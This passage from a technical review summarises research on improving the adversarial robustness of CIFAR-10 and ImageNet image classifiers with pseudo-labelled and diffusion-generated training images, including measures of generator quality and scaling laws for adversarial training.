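The product ỹy is +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. If two thirds of the guesses are correct, the first bracket is about 1/3. The estimate of μ is then too short but points in the right direction, which is all a linear classifier uses. The noise term shrinks as the number of examples grows, so with some wrong labels the method needs more examples but still works.

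Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. They then ran TRADES on the original and pseudo-labelled images together. Accuracy under the strongest of their PGD-type attacks was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network's accuracy is 59.53% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

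Two control experiments help explain the gain. Standard training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra images improve robustness only with adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels of 531,000 extra images with predicted ones. Using the true labels instead improved robust accuracy by at most one point, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than from having their true labels.

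### From real images to generated ones

Few datasets can be supplemented from a larger collection of similar images, and the one used for CIFAR-10, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer available because it contained offensive material. By 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% with images from that collection and 57.14% without them. A group at DeepMind tried to close this gap with a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

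Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues published the first results in March 2021, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. The group later split the work into two updated papers. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) covers the generated images, and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) covers conventional augmentation. The March paper and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* report identical accuracies for the networks trained on a million generated images, so these results are best counted as one experiment.

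The first of the method's three steps is to train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 training set. The generator is a DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), an early diffusion model that work in 2023 replaced. It is unconditional, so in the second step the classifier gives its images pseudo-labels, and sampling continues until each class has 100,000 images. The classifier correctly labels 95.68% of real test images. If it is equally accurate on generated ones, about 43,000 of the million labels are wrong.

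The third step is adversarial training on both sets:

α · E_original [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_generated [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, g(x)) ]

Here g(x) is the label the ordinary classifier predicts, and α sets the mix of original and generated images. At α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 0 the network trains only on generated images. The experiments use TRADES instead of the plain loss.

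Generated images help even though the generator learned only from the same 50,000 images, because they reduce how often the classifier trains on each picture. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs without added data, so the network trained on each original image 400 times, with small random shifts and flips. With generated data, they trained for the equivalent of 800 CIFAR-10 epochs, or about 40 million images, 30% of them original. The network therefore trained on each original image about 240 times and each generated one only 28 times, which gave it much less opportunity to memorise a particular picture and the attack on it.

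### Which images help, and why even bad ones can

Gowal and colleagues began with a crude generator. For each class, they compressed each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, computed the mean and covariance, and drew random images from the corresponding Gaussian distribution. The results are coloured smears with an FID of 117.62. Adding a million of them still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, a wide network with 36 million weights, by 0.93 points at the best ratio, which was 80% original images. With less than 50% original images, robust accuracy fell below that of the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

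They explained this by looking for conditions under which training on generated images would do as well as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, two conditions are sufficient:

1. The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
2. The generator produces realistic images with exactly the same probabilities as the real world does.

The second condition is far too strict for the Gaussian smears. A network of unlimited capacity can do without it if the generator meets two weaker requirements:

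3. No generated image lies within ε of a realistic image that the classifier labels differently.
4. Every region of realistic images has some chance, however small, of appearing in the generated set.

Requirement 3 rules out conflicting labels on nearby images. If a smear labelled "truck" lay within 8/255 of a real ship, the network could not be robust on both. Without such conflicts, a large enough network can reach zero error under attack on the generated set. By requirement 4, the generated set reaches every region of realistic images, so the error is zero there too. The smears then waste some of the network's capacity but do no other harm, and random images are in practice unlikely to be adversarial.

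Real networks have limited capacity, so Gowal and colleagues tested how much violating the conditions reduces robustness. They first replaced the labelling classifier with one that was only 74.47% accurate. The WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images. They then treated images from BigGAN, an older generator, as the real data to be classified, and trained on 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, was 17.37 points more robust than the small ResNet-18. Large networks are much better at learning from the useful images among the bad ones, so small networks need a better generator.

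### Coverage, complementarity and the mixing ratio

Gowal and colleagues compared generators by measuring where their images lie relative to real ones. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and each generator, and passed them through the Inception network, which is also used to compute FID. They then reduced the features to 100 numbers per image and found the nearest neighbour of every generated image.

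Complementarity is the share of these neighbours that come from each of the three sets, ideally a third each. If a generator copied its training images, all the neighbours would be in the training set and the copies would add nothing, although the FID would be almost perfect. Coverage is the share of real images that are the nearest real neighbour of at least one generated image. Even real images don't reach 100%, because some are the nearest neighbour of several images and some of none. For example, the CIFAR-10 training set covers 52.27% of the test set.

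| Source of extra images | Neighbour in training set (%) | Neighbour in test set (%) | Neighbour among generated (%) | Coverage of test set (%) | FID | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian per class | 0.13 | 0.22 | 99.65 | 12.24 | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 11.97 | 12.14 | 75.89 | 33.76 | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 14.97 | 14.81 | 70.22 | 39.06 | 13.78 | 55.99 |
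| StyleGAN2 | 28.13 | 27.22 | 44.65 | 48.29 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 29.29 | 29.17 | 41.54 | 49.10 | 3.15 | 60.73 |

(VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which decodes images from random codes. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones.)

The DDPM's coverage is close to that of a fresh sample of real images. The table also shows why conventional augmentation adds less. For mixup, which blends two training images into one, 90.34% of the neighbours are training images. Coverage ranks all five generators in the same order as robust accuracy does, while FID wrongly puts StyleGAN2 first. However, StyleGAN2 and the DDPM differ by less than a point in coverage but by 2.6 points in robust accuracy, so something besides coverage probably matters too.

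The best ratio depends on the generator. More original images bring the mixture closer to the real distribution but also repeat images the network has already trained on. Training only on DDPM images gave 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 54.44% for the originals alone and 43.34% for BigGAN images alone. The network trained on BigGAN images reached about 95% on unseen BigGAN images. These images vary so little that resisting attacks on them is easy and teaches the network little about real images.

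### CutMix, weight averaging and 100 million images

Rebuffi and colleagues wanted to know why earlier attempts to use stronger augmentation in adversarial training had failed. Their answer involves weight averaging, which keeps a second copy θ′ of the network's weights and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.995, the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 steps, and the final tests use this copy. Averaging works like a vote among recent versions of the network, so it helps most when those versions are all good but make different mistakes. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* confirmed this, finding that the versions had the same total accuracy but differed in their individual predictions.

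Robust overfitting makes averaging less effective, because each new version of the model late in training is worse than the one before. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, prevents this decline. Without averaging, its best robust accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary shifts and crops, but with averaging it was about three points higher. DDPM images also prevent robust overfitting. They were the only generated images to do so in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, which also included BigGAN and VDVAE images.

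The next table combines the two papers' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attack is a mixture of AutoAttack's two PGD versions and MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, this mixture gives nearly the same results as AutoAttack.

| Added images | CutMix | WRN-28-10: clean / robust (%) | WRN-70-16: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 84.32 / 54.44 | 85.29 / 57.14 |
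| None | yes | 86.22 / 57.50 | 87.25 / 60.07 |
| 1 million generated | no | 85.97 / 60.73 | 86.94 / 63.58 |
| 1 million generated | yes | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.54 / 64.20 |
| 100 million generated | no | 87.50 / 63.38 | 88.74 / 66.10 |
| 500,000 real | no | 89.42 / 63.05 | 90.51 / 65.88 |
| 500,000 real | yes | 89.90 / 62.06 | 92.23 / 66.56 |

Under the full AutoAttack, the networks trained with 100 million images scored 63.44% and 66.11%. Adding a million generated images raised both networks' robust accuracy by more than six points, far more than the variation between training runs (ten runs of the WRN-28-10 without added data gave 54.44 ± 0.39%). The effects of CutMix and generated images overlap, since adding CutMix to the generated images did not improve the smaller network's robust accuracy and improved the larger one's by 0.6 points.

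The gain from increasing one million images to 100 million is harder to interpret because Gowal and colleagues also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Some of the additional 2.5 to 2.7 points may therefore come from the longer training. Training for 2,000 epochs uses about 100 million images in total, so each generated image appears at most once on average. Even the ResNet-18 reached 58.50% this way, more than a WRN-70-16, which has 24 times as many weights, had achieved on the original data.

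Both networks still scored 2.3 points higher with half a million real images than with a million generated ones. Matching that score required 100 million generated images and the longer training, and clean accuracy was still nearly two points lower.

The gains varied on other datasets. Generated images raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 2.48 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.07 on SVHN. The gain of 5.10 points on TinyImageNet is less convincing, because the generator had trained on all of ImageNet, which contains many more real images than TinyImageNet. On ImageNet itself, five million generated images added 0.86 points to a ResNet-152 and 0.18 to a ResNet-50 after 200 epochs. The ResNet-152's gain was 2.27 points after 100 epochs, so longer training on the real images removed much of the advantage of adding generated ones.

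### How robustness carries over from generated to real images

Sehwag and colleagues, working independently at the same time, asked what guarantees that a classifier robust on generated images is also robust on real ones. They call the generator's output a proxy distribution. Their measure of robustness is the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong:

Rob(h, D) = average over (x, y) from D of [ min over x′ with h(x′) ≠ y of d(x, x′) ]

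where h is the classifier and D the distribution of labelled images. An image that h already misclassifies counts as zero.

The difference between the real distribution D and the proxy D̃ enters through the conditional Wasserstein distance, written cwd. Imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average, taken over all classes, is the cwd. If both distributions contain the classes in equal proportions, then for every classifier

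| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, D̃) | ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Each real image x is paired with a generated image x″ of the same class. If x′ is the nearest point to x″ that the classifier gets wrong, then x′ is also a successful attack on x, and its distance from x is at most d(x, x″) + d(x″, x′). Averaging over all pairs gives Rob(h, D) ≤ cwd + Rob(h, D̃), and swapping D and D̃ gives the other half.

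As a hypothetical example, if the nearest error is on average 12/255 away for generated images and the cwd is 3/255, the average for real images is at least 9/255. If the cwd were 12/255 or more, the bound would guarantee nothing. Wrong pseudo-labels increase the cwd because they pair real images of one class with generated images of another.

The cwd is hard to calculate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues proposed a substitute called ARC. They trained a second kind of classifier, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones. An ordinary discriminator is no use here: even a four-layer network was right almost 100% of the time for every generator. They therefore let an attacker alter both kinds of image by up to ε and measured how quickly the discriminator's accuracy R(ε) fell towards 50%, the level of guessing:

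ARC = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ( R(ε) − ½ ) dε

If real and generated images are close together, small alterations make them indistinguishable, so ARC is small. Sehwag and colleagues proved that cwd ≥ 4 · ARC, so a generator with a large ARC must be far from the real distribution, but one with a small ARC isn't necessarily close to it. The main evidence for ARC is the following experiment.

They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million images from each of seven generators, without any original images, and tested it on the real CIFAR-10 test set:

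| Training images | Robust accuracy (%) | ARC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 real) | 48.7 | – | – |
| DDPM | 53.1 | 0.06 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0 | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5 | 1.09 | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6 | 1.19 | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7 | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4 | 1.43 | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4 | 1.55 | 4.61 |

ARC correctly ranks all seven generative models by the robust accuracy their images give. FID ranks them poorly. For example, images from WGAN-ALP gave 11 points more robust accuracy than images from DiffBigGAN, although their FID was almost three times as high. Only the DDPM, the one diffusion model among the seven, was better than the real training set. Sehwag and colleagues also used the discriminator to pick the most realistic images, but this added only 0.5 points on average.

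In the main experiment, each batch contained equal numbers of real and DDPM images, and the loss on the real images had a weight of 0.4. A WRN-34-10 reached 60.6% robust and 87.0% clean accuracy, compared with 53.1% and 84.9% for TRADES on the same architecture. Part of this 7.5-point gain may be due to the choice of baseline. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 3.4 points over plain adversarial training but only 1.2 over the best earlier method that Sehwag and colleagues list.

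StyleGAN images lowered the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy slightly, to 52.5%, whereas StyleGAN2 images had raised that of Gowal and colleagues' network by 3.73 points. Gowal and colleagues chose the best ratio of real to generated images for each generator, which may explain part of the difference. Both groups found the DDPM clearly better than any GAN they tested.

DDPM images also helped randomised smoothing, a defence that doesn't train against PGD. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer, which makes it possible to prove that no attack within a certain Euclidean distance can succeed. Sehwag and colleagues guaranteed 66.2% accuracy at a distance of 110/255 using ten million generated images, while Carmon and colleagues guaranteed 63.8% using 500,000 real images.

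### Clean accuracy, and no test on corrupted images

Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues did not test their networks on CIFAR-10-C or any other shifted dataset, nor did Sehwag and colleagues in their main experiments. The closest evidence on the corruption penalty is clean accuracy, one of its two parts. Adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 1.65 points on both the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16. With 100 million, the gains were 3.2 and 3.5 points, respectively.

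This would reduce the penalty only if standard-trained networks gained less from the same images, and neither DeepMind paper reports results for a standard network trained on them. Better robust accuracy also doesn't always mean better clean accuracy. When the ratio was chosen for clean accuracy, StyleGAN2 images improved it by up to 3.45 points and DDPM images by up to 2.05, although DDPM images improved robust accuracy more. A generator chosen for its effect on robust accuracy may therefore not be the best one for accuracy on clean or foggy images.

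Sehwag and colleagues' bound probably guarantees nothing about robustness to fog. It holds for any two sets of labelled images, so D could be foggy test images and D̃ the clear images that a DDPM generates. But fog alters images so much that the distance between the two sets would probably exceed the classifier's average robustness on the clear images, and the bound is uninformative when that happens.

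## A better diffusion model, 2023

By 2023, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) had superseded the DDPM used for the 2021 results. EDM generates an image in only about 20 denoising steps, and its CIFAR-10 images have an FID of 1.82, compared with just over 3 for the DDPM. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether better images would also make classifiers more robust. They kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' training code and settings but replaced the DDPM with EDM.

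### The recipe

For CIFAR-10, the method has four steps:

1. Take a class-conditional EDM that has learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Sample 500,000 images for each of the ten classes, five million in all. Each image's label is the class that the generator received as input.
3. Score every image by the confidence of an ordinary WRN-28-10, and keep the top 20% of each class. This leaves one million images. For larger sets, skip this step and keep everything.
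4. Run TRADES with β = 5. Each batch contains 30% original images, or 20% if the generated set has more than a million images.

An epoch is always 50,000 images, however many generated ones are available. At a ratio of 0.3, that means 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. Training for a given number of epochs therefore takes the same amount of computation with or without generated data.

Wang and colleagues labeled each generated image with the class given to the diffusion model, whereas the 2021 recipes used pseudo-labels. This change probably matters most on CIFAR-100, where their ordinary classifier is right on only 80.47% of test images, compared with 96.15% on CIFAR-10. They also left out CutMix and held back 1,024 training images to choose the version of each network that best resisted a 40-step PGD attack.

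The table compares their networks with the best earlier ones trained on DDPM images, all at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM | 800 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| | 1 million EDM | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
| | 100 million DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| | 20 million EDM | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
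| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM | 800 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| | 1 million EDM | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| | 100 million DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| | 50 million EDM | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM | 800 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| | 1 million EDM | 400 | 70.21 | 38.69 |
| | 50 million EDM | 2,000 | 75.22 | 42.67 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they have the same number of images, number of epochs and batch size. The EDM images added 3.2 points of robust accuracy and 4.1 points of clean accuracy. A million of them were about as useful as the half million real images in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

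Part of the gain comes from the labels. Wang and colleagues also generated images with an unconditional EDM, pseudo-labeled them, and filtered them by confidence in the same way. A WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs on a million of these images reached 89.76% clean and 62.45% robust accuracy, compared with 91.12% and 63.35% for class-conditional images. The class input, which improves both the images and their labels, therefore adds about 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

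*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) roughly reproduces the result in a separate run with 20 million EDM images, 400 epochs and the same network. The run reached 90.33% clean and 63.03% robust accuracy, about a point below Wang and colleagues' 91.17% and 64.27%. That gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs (0.12 to 0.15 points) but small compared with the gain from the images.

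### How many images are enough

In the next experiment, only the number of generated images varies. All networks are WRN-28-10s trained for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512. The last column is the average number of times training uses each generated image, calculated from 35,000 generated images per epoch.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best clean accuracy (%) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Uses per generated image |
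|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86.15 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 89.71 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 91.15 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 2.8 |
| 10 million | 396 | 91.25 | 64.19 | 64.28 | 1.4 |
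| 20 million | 399 | 91.17 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.7 |
| 50 million | 395 | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.3 |

(The best epoch is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on the held-back images, and the best robust accuracy comes from that epoch. The best clean accuracy is the highest at any point in training, so it may come from a different epoch.)

Without generated images, robust overfitting is severe. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks after 91 epochs and then falls by nine points, ending almost 60 points below robust accuracy on the training images. Adding generated images delays the peak and shrinks the decline, which disappears with 500,000 or more.

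The generated images do more than prevent this decline. Stopping at epoch 91 also prevents it, but that network has nine points less robust accuracy than the one trained with a million generated images. The generated images let the network keep learning for another 300 epochs.

Increasing the set from one million generated images to 50 million adds only 1.2 points of robust accuracy and 0.1 of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is too small to use them all. Based on the last column, a simpler reason may be that training uses only 14 million generated images in total over 400 epochs, so most of a set of 50 million is left out.

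Longer training supports this second explanation. With 20 million images and a batch size of 2,048, the same WRN-28-10 reached 63.69% robust accuracy after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400, and its clean accuracy rose from 91.27% to 92.58%. So 400 epochs were too few for this network, though training beyond 1,600 added little. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 slightly lowered the best robust accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

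Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors at the speed Wang and colleagues report. Sampling five million images takes 11 hours on four A100s.

### What the rise in clean accuracy implies for corrupted images

The paper and its appendix include no tests on corrupted images, and corruption benchmarks appear only in the survey of related work. Research often treats adversarial and corruption robustness separately. For example, *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) reports AutoAttack results for networks trained with EDM images, but CIFAR-10-C results only for networks trained on the original dataset.

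Clean accuracy provides some evidence about accuracy on corrupted images. In the quantity experiment, 50 million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.7 points. If corruptions still lowered accuracy by the same number of points, accuracy on corrupted images would also rise by 6.7 points.

The corruption penalty also depends on how the same images affect a standard network. Wang and colleagues didn't train a standard network on generated data, but their ordinary WRN-28-10 already has 96.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which leaves little room for improvement. That is 11.6 points above the network adversarially trained without generated images (84.55%). With generated images, the adversarially trained network reaches 91.24%, so even a perfect standard network would be only 8.8 points ahead. The part of the penalty that comes from lost clean accuracy must therefore have shrunk by at least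 2.8 points.

This argument doesn't work for CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network has 80.47% clean accuracy, so generated images could improve it by more than they improve the adversarially trained one. The argument also doesn't cover the other part of the penalty, the difference between the two networks' corruption drops. In Kireev and colleagues' results, that part made up most of the loss on fog and contrast, and it could have grown or shrunk here without changing clean accuracy.

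Generated images also reduce the advantage of a large β. Without them, Zhang and colleagues gained almost six points of robust accuracy by raising β from 1 to 5. With a million EDM images, raising β from 2 to 5 added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy (62.32% to 63.35%) and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points (92.46% to 91.12%). Raising β further to 8 lowered both. Someone who cares about accuracy in fog as well as under attack might reasonably choose β = 2, although nobody has shown that the extra clean accuracy carries over to foggy images.

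### Does a lower FID mean better training images?

To vary image quality, Wang and colleagues changed the number of denoising steps. Each row below is a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a million generated images:

| Steps | Class-conditional: FID | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Unconditional: FID | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 88.00 | 57.19 |
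| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 89.40 | 61.92 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 89.44 | 62.24 |

They concluded that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. The large differences support this conclusion, since going from five steps to ten greatly improved FID and added about five points of robust accuracy. The five-step values are somewhat uncertain because accuracy was slightly lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, although PGD is the weaker attack. Between 15 and 40 steps, robust accuracy followed FID almost exactly, but it varied by only about 0.3 points for class-conditional images, with one training run per setting.

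A second experiment changed only the sampler, the procedure that carries out the diffusion model's denoising steps. As FID improved from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then 61.46%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.97% to 88.09%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, later found that EDM images with a lower FID also gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation across many network sizes.

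FID tracks robust accuracy much less closely when something other than the denoising changes. Class-conditional images generated in ten steps have a worse FID than unconditional images generated in twenty (2.48 against 1.96) but gave better robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%), presumably because of their labels. Gains in robust accuracy also differ between datasets with similar FID improvements. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images improved FID by about 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With a million images and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 3.6 points over Rebuffi and colleagues' result on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.8 on SVHN.

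Wang and colleagues' FID of 1.82 is for unfiltered EDM images, but the million training images had passed the confidence filter. Siedel and colleagues measured an FID of 2.52 for the released, filtered set. Keeping only images that a classifier labels with high confidence probably makes the set less varied, which raises FID. Outside adversarial training, *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that the images with the lowest FID don't necessarily produce the best classifier.

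The worst images in the experiment, the blurry five-step ones, still raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 4.4 over training without generated data. This agrees with Gowal and colleagues' finding that even coloured smears can help a little.

### Extra augmentation adds almost nothing

CutMix had added little to DDPM images in 2021. Wang and colleagues tested it and four other augmentation methods with a million EDM images, and none improved robust accuracy. The network reached 63.35% with flips and crops only, while the five methods gave between 62.81% (CutMix) and 63.30% (Cutout, which blanks out part of the image). Clean accuracy stayed within 0.15 points of the 91.12% reached with flips and crops.

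*AROID* (2023), which learns a separate augmentation for each image, had a similar result. With 50 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy only from 63.39% to 63.56%. According to the paper, the gain was small because the method works by reducing robust overfitting, and the generated images had already removed most of it.

These results don't show whether augmentation would help on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues tried AutoAugment and RandAugment, which both include colour changes as well as rotations. Such changes might make a network less sensitive to altered lighting without affecting its clean or robust accuracy, the only two quantities they measured.

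### TinyImageNet and borrowed data

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the generators learned only from the dataset's own training images. Results on TinyImageNet show how much this condition matters. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. All four networks are WRN-28-10s, and the last three use a million generated images.

| Generator | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
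|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| DDPM trained on ImageNet (Gowal and colleagues) | 60.95 | 26.66 |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19 | 31.30 |

The EDM trained on ImageNet added 9.7 points of robust accuracy, while the one trained on TinyImageNet added only 1.8. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to come from the additional real images the generator was trained on, although the original-to-generated ratio also differed (0.2 against 0.4). In this respect, the last row is closer to Carmon and colleagues' use of extra photographs than to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

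It's less clear why generated images helped so little when the generator was trained only on TinyImageNet. Larger images with more classes may be harder to generate well. A shortage of images per class can't be the full explanation, because CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class, and generated images helped much more there.

### Trying to need fewer images

Wang and colleagues themselves called it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) tried to make each generated image more useful. They started from Carmon and colleagues' toy problem, in which each real example is yμ plus noise and the extra examples have guessed labels ỹ.

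Suppose the generator produces cyμ plus noise instead. At c = 1 it copies the real distribution, and at c > 1 it moves the two classes further apart. The average that serves as the estimate of μ then gains a factor of c:

average of ỹx = c · (average of ỹy) · μ + (average of the noise)

A larger c helps in two ways. It strengthens the signal μ relative to the noise, and it makes the guessed labels more accurate because the classes overlap less. Ouyang and colleagues proved, under certain conditions on the noise and the number of dimensions d, that the expected error under attack is at most 0.1% if the number of generated examples ñ satisfies

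ñ ≥ (288n/c) · ε²√(d/n)

where n is the number of real labelled examples. Doubling c therefore halves the number of generated examples that the bound requires. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, ten generated examples gave 65.6% robust accuracy at c = 1 and 76.0% at c = 1.5, while ten real ones gave 68.4%. In this toy problem, the most useful generated data are deliberately unlike the real data, which is at odds with the idea that a generator should simply aim for the lowest FID.

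Real images have no single number c to turn up, so Ouyang and colleagues steered the diffusion model with a contrastive loss, which compares the features of images generated in the same batch:

ℓ(a, p) = −log [ g(a, p) / Σₖ≠ₐ g(a, k) ], with g(a, k) = exp( f(a)·f(k) / τ )

Here f(a) is the list of features that a trained classifier computes for image a, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images from dissimilar ones. The partner p can be the same image at the previous denoising step. The loss is small when a resembles its partner more than it resembles the rest of the batch. At every step, the method adds λ times the gradient of this loss to the model's estimate of the noise. Because the sampler removes the estimated noise, this moves the image in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes images in the batch easier to tell apart. A variant gives extra weight to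 the most similar images from other classes.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a WRN-28-10, averaged over three runs. DDIM is a faster way of sampling from a DDPM.

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM with guidance | DDPM | DDPM with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
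| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

Without generated images the network scored 50.42%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from adding generated images, with or without guidance. Guidance changed the result by between −0.1 and +0.7 points, with standard deviations of up to 0.3, and its effect on clean accuracy was mixed. A set of 200,000 guided images was less useful than a million unguided ones. On a dataset of traffic signs, guidance raised robust accuracy from 56.01% to 56.27%.

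Later work on the same problem has focused on choosing images. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) calculates the importance of each image in a small set, estimates it for the rest from their nearest neighbours, and discards the least useful images. This still requires generating the full set first. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) avoids this by using clusters of image features to guide the diffusion model during generation.

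## Larger models, more images and ImageNet, 2024 to 2026

Wang and colleagues' networks kept improving with longer training and more images, but the limit of these gains was unknown. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for it using scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use such formulas to plan large training runs.

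Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. With rare exceptions, each image appeared only once in training, so the results reflect the value of each new image.

### How the loss depends on network size, images and quality

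For a network with N weights trained on M images, the main formula is

L = A/Nᵃ + B′/Mᵇ + E′

L is the TRADES loss on the test set. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows, while E′ remains even if both are unlimited. Image quality changes two of the constants:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)ˢ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)ʳ

With perfect images, FID is zero and both factors equal 1. Worse images raise the loss that no amount of training can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, a and b to 40 training runs with images from their best generator, then fitted r and s to runs with three other generator settings. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two settings left out of the fit.

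The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822 · N · M arithmetic operations, so doubling the network halves the number of images it can train on. The split is best when a small percentage change in either direction gains nothing, which happens at

a · A/Nᵃ = b · B′/Mᵇ

Since the product N · M is fixed for a given amount of computation, the best network size N grows as the computation to the power b/(a + b), and the best number of images M as the computation to the power a/(a + b). For good images, the exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, so ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.0 times larger and about 3.3 times as many images. For the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, which means a network 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as many images, because extra images help less when they are poor.

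By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 on over three times as many images, which was possible because it has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points more than the larger one, with almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%).

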